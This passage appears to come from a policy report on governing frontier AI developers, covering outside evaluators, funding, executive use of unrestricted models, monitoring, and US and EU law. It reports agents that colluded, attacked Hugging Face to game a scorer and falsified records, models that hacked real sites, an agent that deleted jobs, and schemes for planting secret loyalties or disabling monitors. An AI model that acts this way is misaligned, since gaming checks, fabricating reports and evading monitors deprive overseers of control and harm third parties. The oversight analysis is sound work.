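They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also falsified their own records, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small fabrications.

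The findings on company practice were much more limited. METR reports that the agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that did not keep users' activity separate. This was a flaw in OpenAI's set-up, but METR does not report who approved the set-up, whether anyone objected, or what executives knew. Two employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier about weak monitoring in tests, but METR had no mandate to examine decisions from that period.

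METR had proposed a much broader kind of inquiry on July 28, the day before its first visit. The Decoder reports that investigators would trace misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site. They raised questions in a first report and pointed out gaps in the data in a second, and each time OpenAI invited them back and gave them more access. An evaluator that can write "we could not check this" has some bargaining power, because a company that wants a credible report will often prefer to supply the missing evidence.

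But METR also admits that two concerns influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. It depends on good working relationships with developers, and it knew that a painful inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR had taken no fee, but an evaluator that needs executives to invite it can depend on them almost as much as one that needs their money.

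| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Size of the team | Six people | Six people for four months | Three people for six days |
| What it covers | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion by models | Seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour |
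| Contact with staff | Much as between colleagues | Approved staff, and others through OpenAI | Staff who answered questions and collected data |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence | Any non-public information beyond scope and terms |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they left out anything important |

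### Whether anyone examines the executives' decisions

Most of these arrangements are about models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the company's claims about their abilities and safeguards. The four agreements of 2026 go further into training and internal use, but their published subjects don't include any executive's decisions. Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which could reveal a manager's poor decision, but its task is to find out how the interventions affected the model.

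Anthropic's external reviews test a judgement by its leaders. METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the research threshold, which called into question a conclusion that the chief executive and the RSO had both approved. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It gave a different reason, so the review may not have caused the change, but readers could compare the review with the declaration. The reviewers can also publish concerns about how Anthropic treats them.

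Those reviews don't trace what leaders did with warnings. METR's embedded team could, because it is free to report on incidents and company practices, including a chief executive ignoring a safety flag. But legally privileged material is off limits, so executives could keep part of what happened from the team by discussing the flag with the company's lawyers. An evaluator should therefore report how often this exception blocked its questions. A sudden increase around a controversial launch would give the independent directors a reason to review the privileged material themselves, since they can normally see what the lawyers wrote.

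A board that wants an outside view of its executives' decisions could have an outside evaluator work with its internal auditors. Each year, the independent directors would pick two or three releases without consulting management. The auditors would collect the test results, warnings and recommendations that existed on the day of each decision, then remove the decision and anything that revealed what happened later. The evaluator would use this file to judge whether the evidence supported a release. The directors would compare that judgment with the chief executive's decision only after the evaluator had made it.

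One disagreement would prove little, because experts often interpret the same evidence differently. If the evaluator would have waited in most cases and the chief executive went ahead in all of them, the directors would have good reason to ask why. The evaluator would sometimes recognise a famous model, so this comparison works better for internal deployments that were never reported in the news.

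None of the published terms described here gives executives a deadline for answering an evaluator's findings. The board can easily add one by giving management 30 days to accept or dispute each finding in writing. The evaluator would then test any fix the company claims to have made. Directors should worry if the same finding appears in two consecutive reports, or if management says a problem is solved but won't let the evaluator check.

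### Who should pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding evaluators, like those for access and reporting, are still unsettled. The main options are fees from the developer, donations, and a shared fund that all developers pay into.

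Fees are the simplest way to fund an outside evaluator. The company that creates the risk pays, and funding grows with the amount of work. But the evaluator may start to protect its income. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from one developer and believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%. The report would cost it an expected $2 million a year. Apollo Research recuses any employee with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. This addresses a researcher's shares but not Apollo's own need for future contracts.

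An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from the developers it assesses. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so an evaluator can reach a useful size this way. But donors can lose interest or have stakes of their own. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and if some of that money reached evaluators, the evaluators' budgets could depend on Anthropic's share price. An evaluator should publish the names of its large donors and their holdings in AI companies. Donor-funded evaluators still depend on developers for access. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

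Under a shared fund, each developer would pay a compulsory levy, and a separate body would choose and pay each company's evaluator. This is closest to the Gujarat reform, in which auditors reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them. The cost would be small. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion would raise $16.8 million. At that rate, the levy would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly as much as METR raised in six months.

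A levy has serious problems, though. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. Random assignment might send a team with no knowledge of biology to judge a biological risk. Regular rotation would prevent evaluators from growing too close to a company, but each new team would spend months learning how the company works. Developers would also have a strong incentive to lobby the body that makes the assignments. A workable version might let that body choose among qualified evaluators, keep each in place for two or three years, and let a company object only for a stated reason, such as an evaluator's ties to a rival.

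The fund wouldn't help much unless the assigned evaluator also had a right of access. If a developer had to pay the levy but could still refuse access to its training records, it would keep the power that mattered most in the Hugging Face inquiry. Only a law, or an agreement that every large developer signed and couldn't easily leave, could provide that right.

Meanwhile, a board can adopt part of the design on its own. The independent directors can pay for evaluations from a budget that management doesn't control, and sign three-year contracts with evaluators instead of one-year contracts. Each contract can let the evaluator keep its full fee if executives cut off its access, and require the evaluator to tell the public about the cutoff.

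## Checking how leaders themselves use the most capable systems

Directors, auditors and outside evaluators mostly examine what a company does with its models, and may never learn how the chief executive personally uses one. A leader who has never approved a dangerous launch could still use an unreleased model to look for weaknesses in a rival's computers, plan a campaign against a regulator, or work out which employees talk to journalists.

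Leaders can use models that nobody outside the company can. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed Model 2, a system the company intends to keep for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) says that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, although it was only about a month ahead on a broader measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Their restrictions differ, however, as Fable 5 has broader filters on harmful requests and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

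Executives can also order changes to a model's training, and they have authority over the people who would enforce the rules against them. A chief executive may be able to order staff to provide a model without its filters, whereas an engineer would have to ask for one.

### The argument that leaders could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme form of misuse in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that did those jobs and obeyed one person would remove that check. The three authors estimate that if such systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or billions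 of copies by 2030.

The obedience could be open, as when a government buys military robots that put the head of state's orders first. It could also be a secret loyalty, where a model works for one person or a small group and conceals this from everyone else who relies on it. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until a secretly loyal model was working inside an army. Leaders could also keep the strongest system to themselves, perhaps citing security, and use it for strategy, persuasion or hacking while nobody else had anything comparable.

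In one of the authors' examples, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and no one is plotting anything at first. Some of the staff want it to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, but managers argue successfully that this would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out any unethical order that is legal, which could one day include an order to plant a secret loyalty.

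#### Objections and replies

No leader of a developer is publicly known to have tried anything like this, and Forethought conceded in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. It argues that safeguards have to be ready before AI becomes that capable. This is a good argument for logs and approval rules, which are easy to put in place and have other uses, but a weaker one for measures that would slow a company down for years.

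Forethought argues that even if an army tests its AI systems before trusting them, a developer far ahead of its overseers could hide a loyalty in those systems. It cites experiments in which researchers built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Those experiments don't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of retraining, or that everyone who helped to plant it would keep quiet.

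Competition between developers would help, since one leader's systems would then face others of similar strength. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project but thinks executives at one of several rivals could still exploit their position.

Anthropic's August Risk Report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. It argues that a capable hidden flaw would be hard to insert undetected, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The argument about motive is reasonable for a typical engineer but weaker for a chief executive, who might expect to end up in charge and wouldn't think of the result as a catastrophe.

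Finally, a leader who wanted to seize power could remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but replies that no leader can alone remove a control that outsiders run, and that a leader may never form such a plan without an easy opportunity. A control can therefore be useful to a board even if a determined chief executive could defeat it, as long as defeating it would attract attention.

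### Anthropic's recommendation and its own plan

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind staff "up to and including the company's CEO". With these in place, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use AI to cause a catastrophe. But the measures Anthropic lists are compartmentalization (limits on who can reach what) and "controls and/or monitoring", so a company could rely mostly on monitoring and leave much of the chief executive's access unchanged.

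Anthropic calls its own plan to log AI development "eyes on everything". An AI would search the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, security threats, and training that departs from the constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. Executives are insiders, so the records may well cover them, but the public text doesn't specify this. Records also show only what somebody has already done, whereas the recommendation is about preventing it.

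| | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it names | Employees and contractors, including the chief executive | "Insiders", both human and AI |
| What it aims for | Nobody can get round the rules on internal use | Complete records, with AI searching them |
| Whether Anthropic is committed to it | Not on its own | A public goal, not a hard commitment |
| When | Once AI can automate research | By January 1, 2027 |

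There is little public evidence of progress. The goal had the same wording and target date on October 19, 2026, as in May, and Anthropic's log of updates to its safety roadmap has entries on several other goals but none on this one. In the roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that AI could automate research as soon as early 2027 and expected the records to be ready by then. But it declared the research threshold met on November 10, about seven weeks before the target date. Anthropic based that declaration on future models, so the records may still have been ready in time, though only barely.

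The August Risk Report gives a better idea of what Anthropic can currently see. ai.rud.is lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's two monitors read. One reads all the reasoning from common agent tools. The other reads 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else.

Suppose an executive has 100 improper exchanges with a model, and all of them fall into the last group. The chance that the monitor reads even one is

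1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or 2%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance would be about 18%. Sampling makes sense for the traffic of thousands of employees and their agents, but a company has perhaps twenty senior executives and could check everything they do at very little cost.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, that it had since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It also reported that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Neither measure clearly deals with an executive who chats with a model rather than running an agent, or who weakens the safeguards on purpose.

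OpenAI also monitors its internal agents, and evaluators from METR and Redwood tested that monitoring in the summer. But a system built to catch disobedient agents could easily miss an agent that carries out an improper order. A director at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI can ask for the document that binds the chief executive to the rules on internal use and the name of someone who checks compliance. If the company can produce neither, it has no equivalent of Anthropic's recommendation.

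### Written rules, accounts and approvals

The first control is a written list of what leaders may not do with the company's models. It could forbid training a model to have an undisclosed loyalty, removing safeguards without approval, and using a model to identify or discredit critics. The board should approve the list, which should name the chief executive because staff may otherwise assume that it covers only staff. A rule that permits "any legitimate business purpose" is a warning sign, since the chief executive usually decides what the company's business includes.

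Forethought wants models to follow such rules themselves, for example by refusing to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Anthropic similarly instructs Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Such refusals would be useful because a leader can't threaten a model's career as they could an employee's. But staff also work with versions that have had their refusals removed, and Anthropic at first aimed to check training data against the constitution only for its mainline models.

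No account should be exempt from logging and monitoring. The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted many jobs. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic learned of this from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Nothing suggests the employee was an executive or had bad intentions. Someone with bad intentions would have been more careful not to delete anything.

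Exemptions can also cover many people for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A company should therefore never let one switch disable both a safeguard and its log. An auditor can look for exempt accounts by comparing the list of everyone who can access a model with everyone who appears in the logs.

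Two people should have to approve the riskiest kinds of access. Anthropic already requires this for access to model weights. But it has withheld caveats on six of its ten main security controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-person requirement has exceptions. Its current security standard also does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

The two approvers need different bosses. Suppose that each of them, left alone, would wrongly approve one improper request in five. If they judge independently, both approve only 4% of improper requests. Now suppose that both report to the chief executive, who presses hard enough on half of the requests that both give in. The share they approve rises to

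0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52

or 52%. The second signature then adds very little. It would be better for one approver to work in security or engineering and the other to report to the board, as the head of internal audit should.

### Records that leaders cannot alter, and alerts that go past them

A chief executive who can't avoid the log may still be able to edit it. One protection is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside law firm each day, nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed. The firm learns nothing about the log's contents from the fingerprints.

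Fingerprints can prove that nobody changed the records, but not that the records are complete. To check completeness, the auditor can compare them with chip use, which is hard to hide because the machines consume power and someone pays for them. If data centre records show 10,000 chip-hours in a week and the logged work accounts for 9,400, somebody has to explain the other 600. Most of the gap will probably be maintenance and failed jobs, but it would also include any hidden training run.

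Someone then has to act on what the records show. At Anthropic, software filters the monitors' alerts and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who study how to control AI. These researchers are probably the best people to judge a misbehaving agent, but they are badly placed to judge the chief executive, who is several levels above them and controls their team's budget. Alerts about senior leaders should go directly to an independent director and to someone outside the company, who can then use the procedure for safety flags about a leader.

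### Auditing models for hidden loyalties

If a leader planted a secret loyalty in a model, a log might not reveal it, so somebody also has to examine the models. Forethought recommends scrutinising the model, its training data and the code that trained it. In a 2025 exercise run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and had four teams look for it. Three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while a fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The exercise was very small, and a chief executive's secret loyalty might be much better hidden, but the result suggests that an auditor who can only send questions to a finished model shouldn't give much assurance.

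In October, Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data and rewards against its constitution. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a recent repeat again found nothing. That is a fair reason to drop a check for accidental drift, but a less convincing one for deliberate tampering, because the possibility of a check can also deter people. However, this check looked for glaring inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so it probably wouldn't have found a well-hidden loyalty. An unannounced check by outsiders, on data they choose, would be better than bringing back the same check.

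Under the same retired goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete. This is convenient for research, but a model with a hidden loyalty could act on that loyalty before the audit ended, including by helping to train its successor.

### A request for an unrestricted model

Suppose the chief executive writes to the head of infrastructure to ask for the newest internal model, with its refusals removed, on separate machines with logging turned off. The chief executive says it is for "a confidential project".

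There may be a good explanation. The company might be thinking of buying a listed chip designer, in which case a leak could move the share price and break the law. The normal model might also have refused to analyse weaknesses in the chip designer's computer security.

Under the rules above, the head of infrastructure can't grant the request and passes it to the head of security and the head of internal audit. They ask for the purpose, the safeguards to be removed, the data involved and an end date. Once they know about the purchase, they can see that the project needs the secrecy the chief executive asked for, but that very little of it needs an unrestricted model.

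They therefore approve the normal model on separate machines for 14 days. Logging stays on, but the company encrypts the logs and gives the keys to the lead independent director and an outside law firm. A professional security tester, who does this work every week, uses machines with no internet connection to answer the question about the target's weaknesses.

Those machines are a sensible precaution even if everyone is honest. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted unprompted against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. A chief executive using an unrestricted model with good intentions could cause the same kind of accident.

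Suppose the chief executive really wants to find out who has been talking to a journalist. Having to give a purpose may be enough to make the chief executive drop the request. If the chief executive lies and says the work is for an acquisition, the logs will show questions about employees' messages that don't fit that purpose, and the independent director will receive an alert. The chief executive could still use a rival's public model on a personal computer, but that model would have its normal restrictions and no access to the company's files.

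If a leader's access began on Friday but the approvals are dated Monday, the procedure has probably failed. A 14-day permission renewed ten times is another bad sign. An auditor should also check for requests that the approvers never saw, because a head of infrastructure who wants to please the boss may treat a leader's request as routine maintenance.

### When the monitor is an AI system

Nobody can read all of a large developer's logs, so an AI system has to do most of the monitoring, and the company usually builds that system itself. Anthropic's monitors are versions of Claude, and ai.rud.is reports that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. A leader could have someone rewrite the monitor's instructions, raise its alert threshold, or add a filter that discards certain cases. If a leader had made a family of models secretly loyal to them, a monitor from that family might ignore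 the behaviour it should report.

Monitoring can also fail when no one interferes with it. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed old runs after the events at OpenAI.

A board can reduce the first problem by requiring the head of internal audit to approve any change management proposes to the monitor's instructions or filters before it takes effect. Anthropic's work on verifying outputs would help. The company now signs all its internal model traffic and has a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This could show that the approved monitor was running rather than a substitute, but not that whoever trained those weights was honest.

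The company can also use another developer's model as a second monitor. If that model has open weights, the company can run it on its own machines without sending secrets to a rival. It would probably be less capable, but it is unlikely to share a loyalty that somebody planted in the company's own models.

Outsiders should then test the whole system. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in February and March and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed. METR's embedded team could also plant 40 improper requests in the logs, half under the names of ordinary engineers and half under the names of executives. If the monitor catches 18 of the engineers' 20 requests but only nine of the executives', the system is protecting executives, even if no one intended it to.

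### What nuclear weapons and pathogen programmes can teach

Other fields with catastrophic risks screen the people who have access. The American military has run a personnel reliability programme for nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and US law requires checks on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

| | Nuclear weapons | The most dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs clearance | People who handle, guard or control the weapons | Everyone with access to the pathogens |
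| Checks before access | Background investigation, medical and mental health records, drug and alcohol use, interview | A federal check for disqualifying facts such as serious crimes, plus the laboratory's own assessment of suitability |
| Checks afterwards | Supervisors, doctors and colleagues report changes | The laboratory keeps assessing staff, who can report themselves or colleagues |
| Whether it reaches the top | It does not cover the president, who can order a launch | People who own or control a private company must pass the federal check |

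In the 1970s and 1980s, the military withdrew thousands of certifications a year under the nuclear programme, for reasons such as alcohol, drugs or poor performance. The number of withdrawals doesn't measure how many dangerous people the programme missed.

Some of the known failures to vet insiders are serious. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for years at an Army laboratory. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and some scientists still doubt the FBI's conclusion. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of that history if anyone had followed up.

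Screening individuals also does little to fix a bad culture. All missile launch officers have to pass the reliability checks, but in 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 of them in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests. Air Force leaders partly blamed a culture in which commanders treated anything less than a perfect score as failure.

Above all, the nuclear programme does not cover the person with the most power. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A country may have reason to accept this, because a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. A chief executive almost never has to loosen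 a model's restrictions that quickly.

AI developers could reasonably screen the few hundred people who can copy weights or change training code for debts, undisclosed outside ties and blackmail risks. They should leave out mental health unless a doctor sees a specific danger, because people who fear losing their job may avoid treatment. For the chief executive, screening probably matters less than having someone who can withdraw access. A board can copy that part of the nuclear programme by letting an independent director suspend any leader's access to unreleased models for ten working days, a power that is much easier to use than dismissal.

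### Privacy, secrets, emergencies and dissent

Executives will object that such monitoring is intrusive. They do discuss illnesses, pay and family matters at work, and all of it may appear in their conversations with a model. The company can give them a separate account on its public product for personal questions. It can also have software screen the work account, so that a person reads only what the software flags. The system should also log everyone who opens an executive's records.

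Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees the records than to keep no records. An independent director already has a duty to keep the company's secrets.

Any authorised person should be able to stop a model or tighten a restriction alone, but loosening a restriction should require two people. If waiting for a second person would be dangerous, such as during an attack on the company's servers at night, one person should be able to open emergency access for four hours. Doing so should immediately alert the independent director and lead to a review within two working days, and the logs should keep running throughout. A leader who declares an emergency every month may be avoiding the normal procedure.

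The most serious objection is that leaders could use the monitoring against their critics. Complete records of who read what, searchable by AI, would be very effective for finding the author of an anonymous safety flag. Even without such records, OpenAI's leak investigation in September ended in the dismissal of three safety researchers. "Concerning behaviour by insiders" could easily come to include talking to an evaluator. If the records cover everybody except the executives, or if only the executives can search them, the monitoring gives leaders more power.

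A board can limit this by defining concerning behaviour narrowly, as acts such as copying weights, disabling safeguards or altering records. The definition should exclude contact with directors, regulators and approved evaluators. Before anyone searches a named employee's records, a person outside management should have to approve the reason in writing. The independent director should receive a list of these searches every month and compare it with the list of people who recently raised safety flags. If employees who raised flags are several times as likely as their colleagues to have been searched, the director should suspend the searches and find out who asked for them.

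## Legal duties, mandatory audits and the personal liability of executives

Most of the checks described so far exist because a company agreed to them. Founders who control a board can abolish a director's power to suspend the founders' access to models, and executives who invited an evaluator can usually dismiss it. A legal duty removes that choice if somebody enforces it and the penalty is large enough to matter to the decision-makers.

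### What the laws require

| | Main duty | Whom it binds | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start | Whether it reaches executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit, a published safety framework and incident reports | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney general: $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Company only |
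| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | Mainly the same companies | Attorney general: $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | Company only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Mainly the same companies | Attorney general: $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 | Company only |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for approving organisations that verify AI safety | A state agency, and organisations that want its approval | The agency: loss of approval | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No |
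| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | Anyone who audits compliance with state law on AI | The agency: removal from the register and referral for enforcement | January 1, 2029 | No, but it restricts individual auditors |
| EU code of practice | Clear responsibility for severe risks at each level of the company | Developers that signed it | European Commission, under the AI Act: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The company pays, but must give executives specific tasks |

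A developer can't avoid the state laws by moving its headquarters. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws on developers cover any company if users in those states can access its models.

Only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. California and New York require them to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described commitment rather than an audit mandate.

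#### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an auditor will check whether a developer complied with the act and assess the developer's internal controls. In the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, those controls include whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties. An auditor could therefore report that a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no real power.

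Under the Senate text's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one every year. The text doesn't specify who inside the company makes the choice, so it could be the chief executive. Much the same arrangement failed in Gujarat, even though the auditors' fees there didn't formally depend on the result. A board can fix most of this by having its independent directors hire the auditor for three years.

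The audit covers whether a company follows its own rules, not whether its decisions are good. In the earlier example of a release gate, the chief executive overrode the safety committee four times without recording a reason. An Illinois auditor should report those overrides because the company's rules required a recorded reason. If the chief executive had written "competitive pressure" each time, the company would have complied.

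Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Under the Senate text, the attorney general also gets a redacted copy, which makes it hard for the state to judge whether a redaction hides an embarrassing finding. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer has no duty to adopt them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside assessment needs several things, including compulsory repair of deficiencies, to avoid becoming "a checkbox exercise".

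The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier worked example, a three-month delay cost the company $4.5 billion, and a $3 million fine is less than 0.1% of that. The publicity from a bad audit or a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that private individuals can't sue under the act, so only the attorney general can enforce it.

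#### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating auditors before it requires any audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for approving independent verification organisations, but the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one.

AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. The Illinois rule covers only financial interests, so the joint business group that Accenture runs with Anthropic might be acceptable there but would be difficult to defend in California. AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe any gaps in the access they received.

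An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

Lawmakers can also use audits to reduce accountability. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would have freed developers from liability for critical harms that they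 did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a law, a company that had published both documents would owe victims nothing for critical harms caused by its chief executive's negligence.

#### The EU code of practice

AI developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, and the simplest way to show that they do is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the act still applies to it.

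The code has a commitment on assigning responsibility for systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company is presumed to meet it if

- a board committee or other independent body oversees how the company handles these risks
- the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates
- another executive, who runs neither research nor products, supports and monitors them
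- a head of internal audit or similar person gives the board assurance that the system works.

This is close to the three lines model with a board committee on top. It would rule out a chief risk officer who also runs the research department. But the code lets companies adapt the arrangement to their own structure, and it doesn't specify who can dismiss the person who gives the assurance. The possible fine is much larger than in the American states. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

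### The FRONTIER Act and the FTC inquiry

No federal law yet requires outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backed it in September, when it was still a proposal. DLA Piper (2026) describes a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit developers.

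The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI's potential harms to consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced the inquiry on September 30, the morning after he attended the signing of a White House safety accord by several of the companies he was investigating. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump appointed him days later to a task force that manages the government's relations with those companies, and that the inquiry was still under way in mid-October.

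The FTC can name executives in its orders. Its 2023 order over a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. He must set up a security programme at any future company he leads that handles data on more than 25,000 people. A similar order would still bind the leader of an AI developer after a move to another company, whereas a fine on the developer would not.

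### The White House accord and the industry's own standards body

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

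The accord's written commitments go further for some companies than any American law. Meta and xAI have had no board committee with real power over their founders, and their leaders have now promised an independent one. But the committee would oversee controls, and the accord does not give it the power to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. There is also no penalty for a company that ignores the accord. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A director can ask each company for the committee's members, the auditor's name and the date of the first report. A company that still can't provide these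 details after a year has probably not kept its promise.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now plan to go ahead without the government and hope to launch by early 2027.

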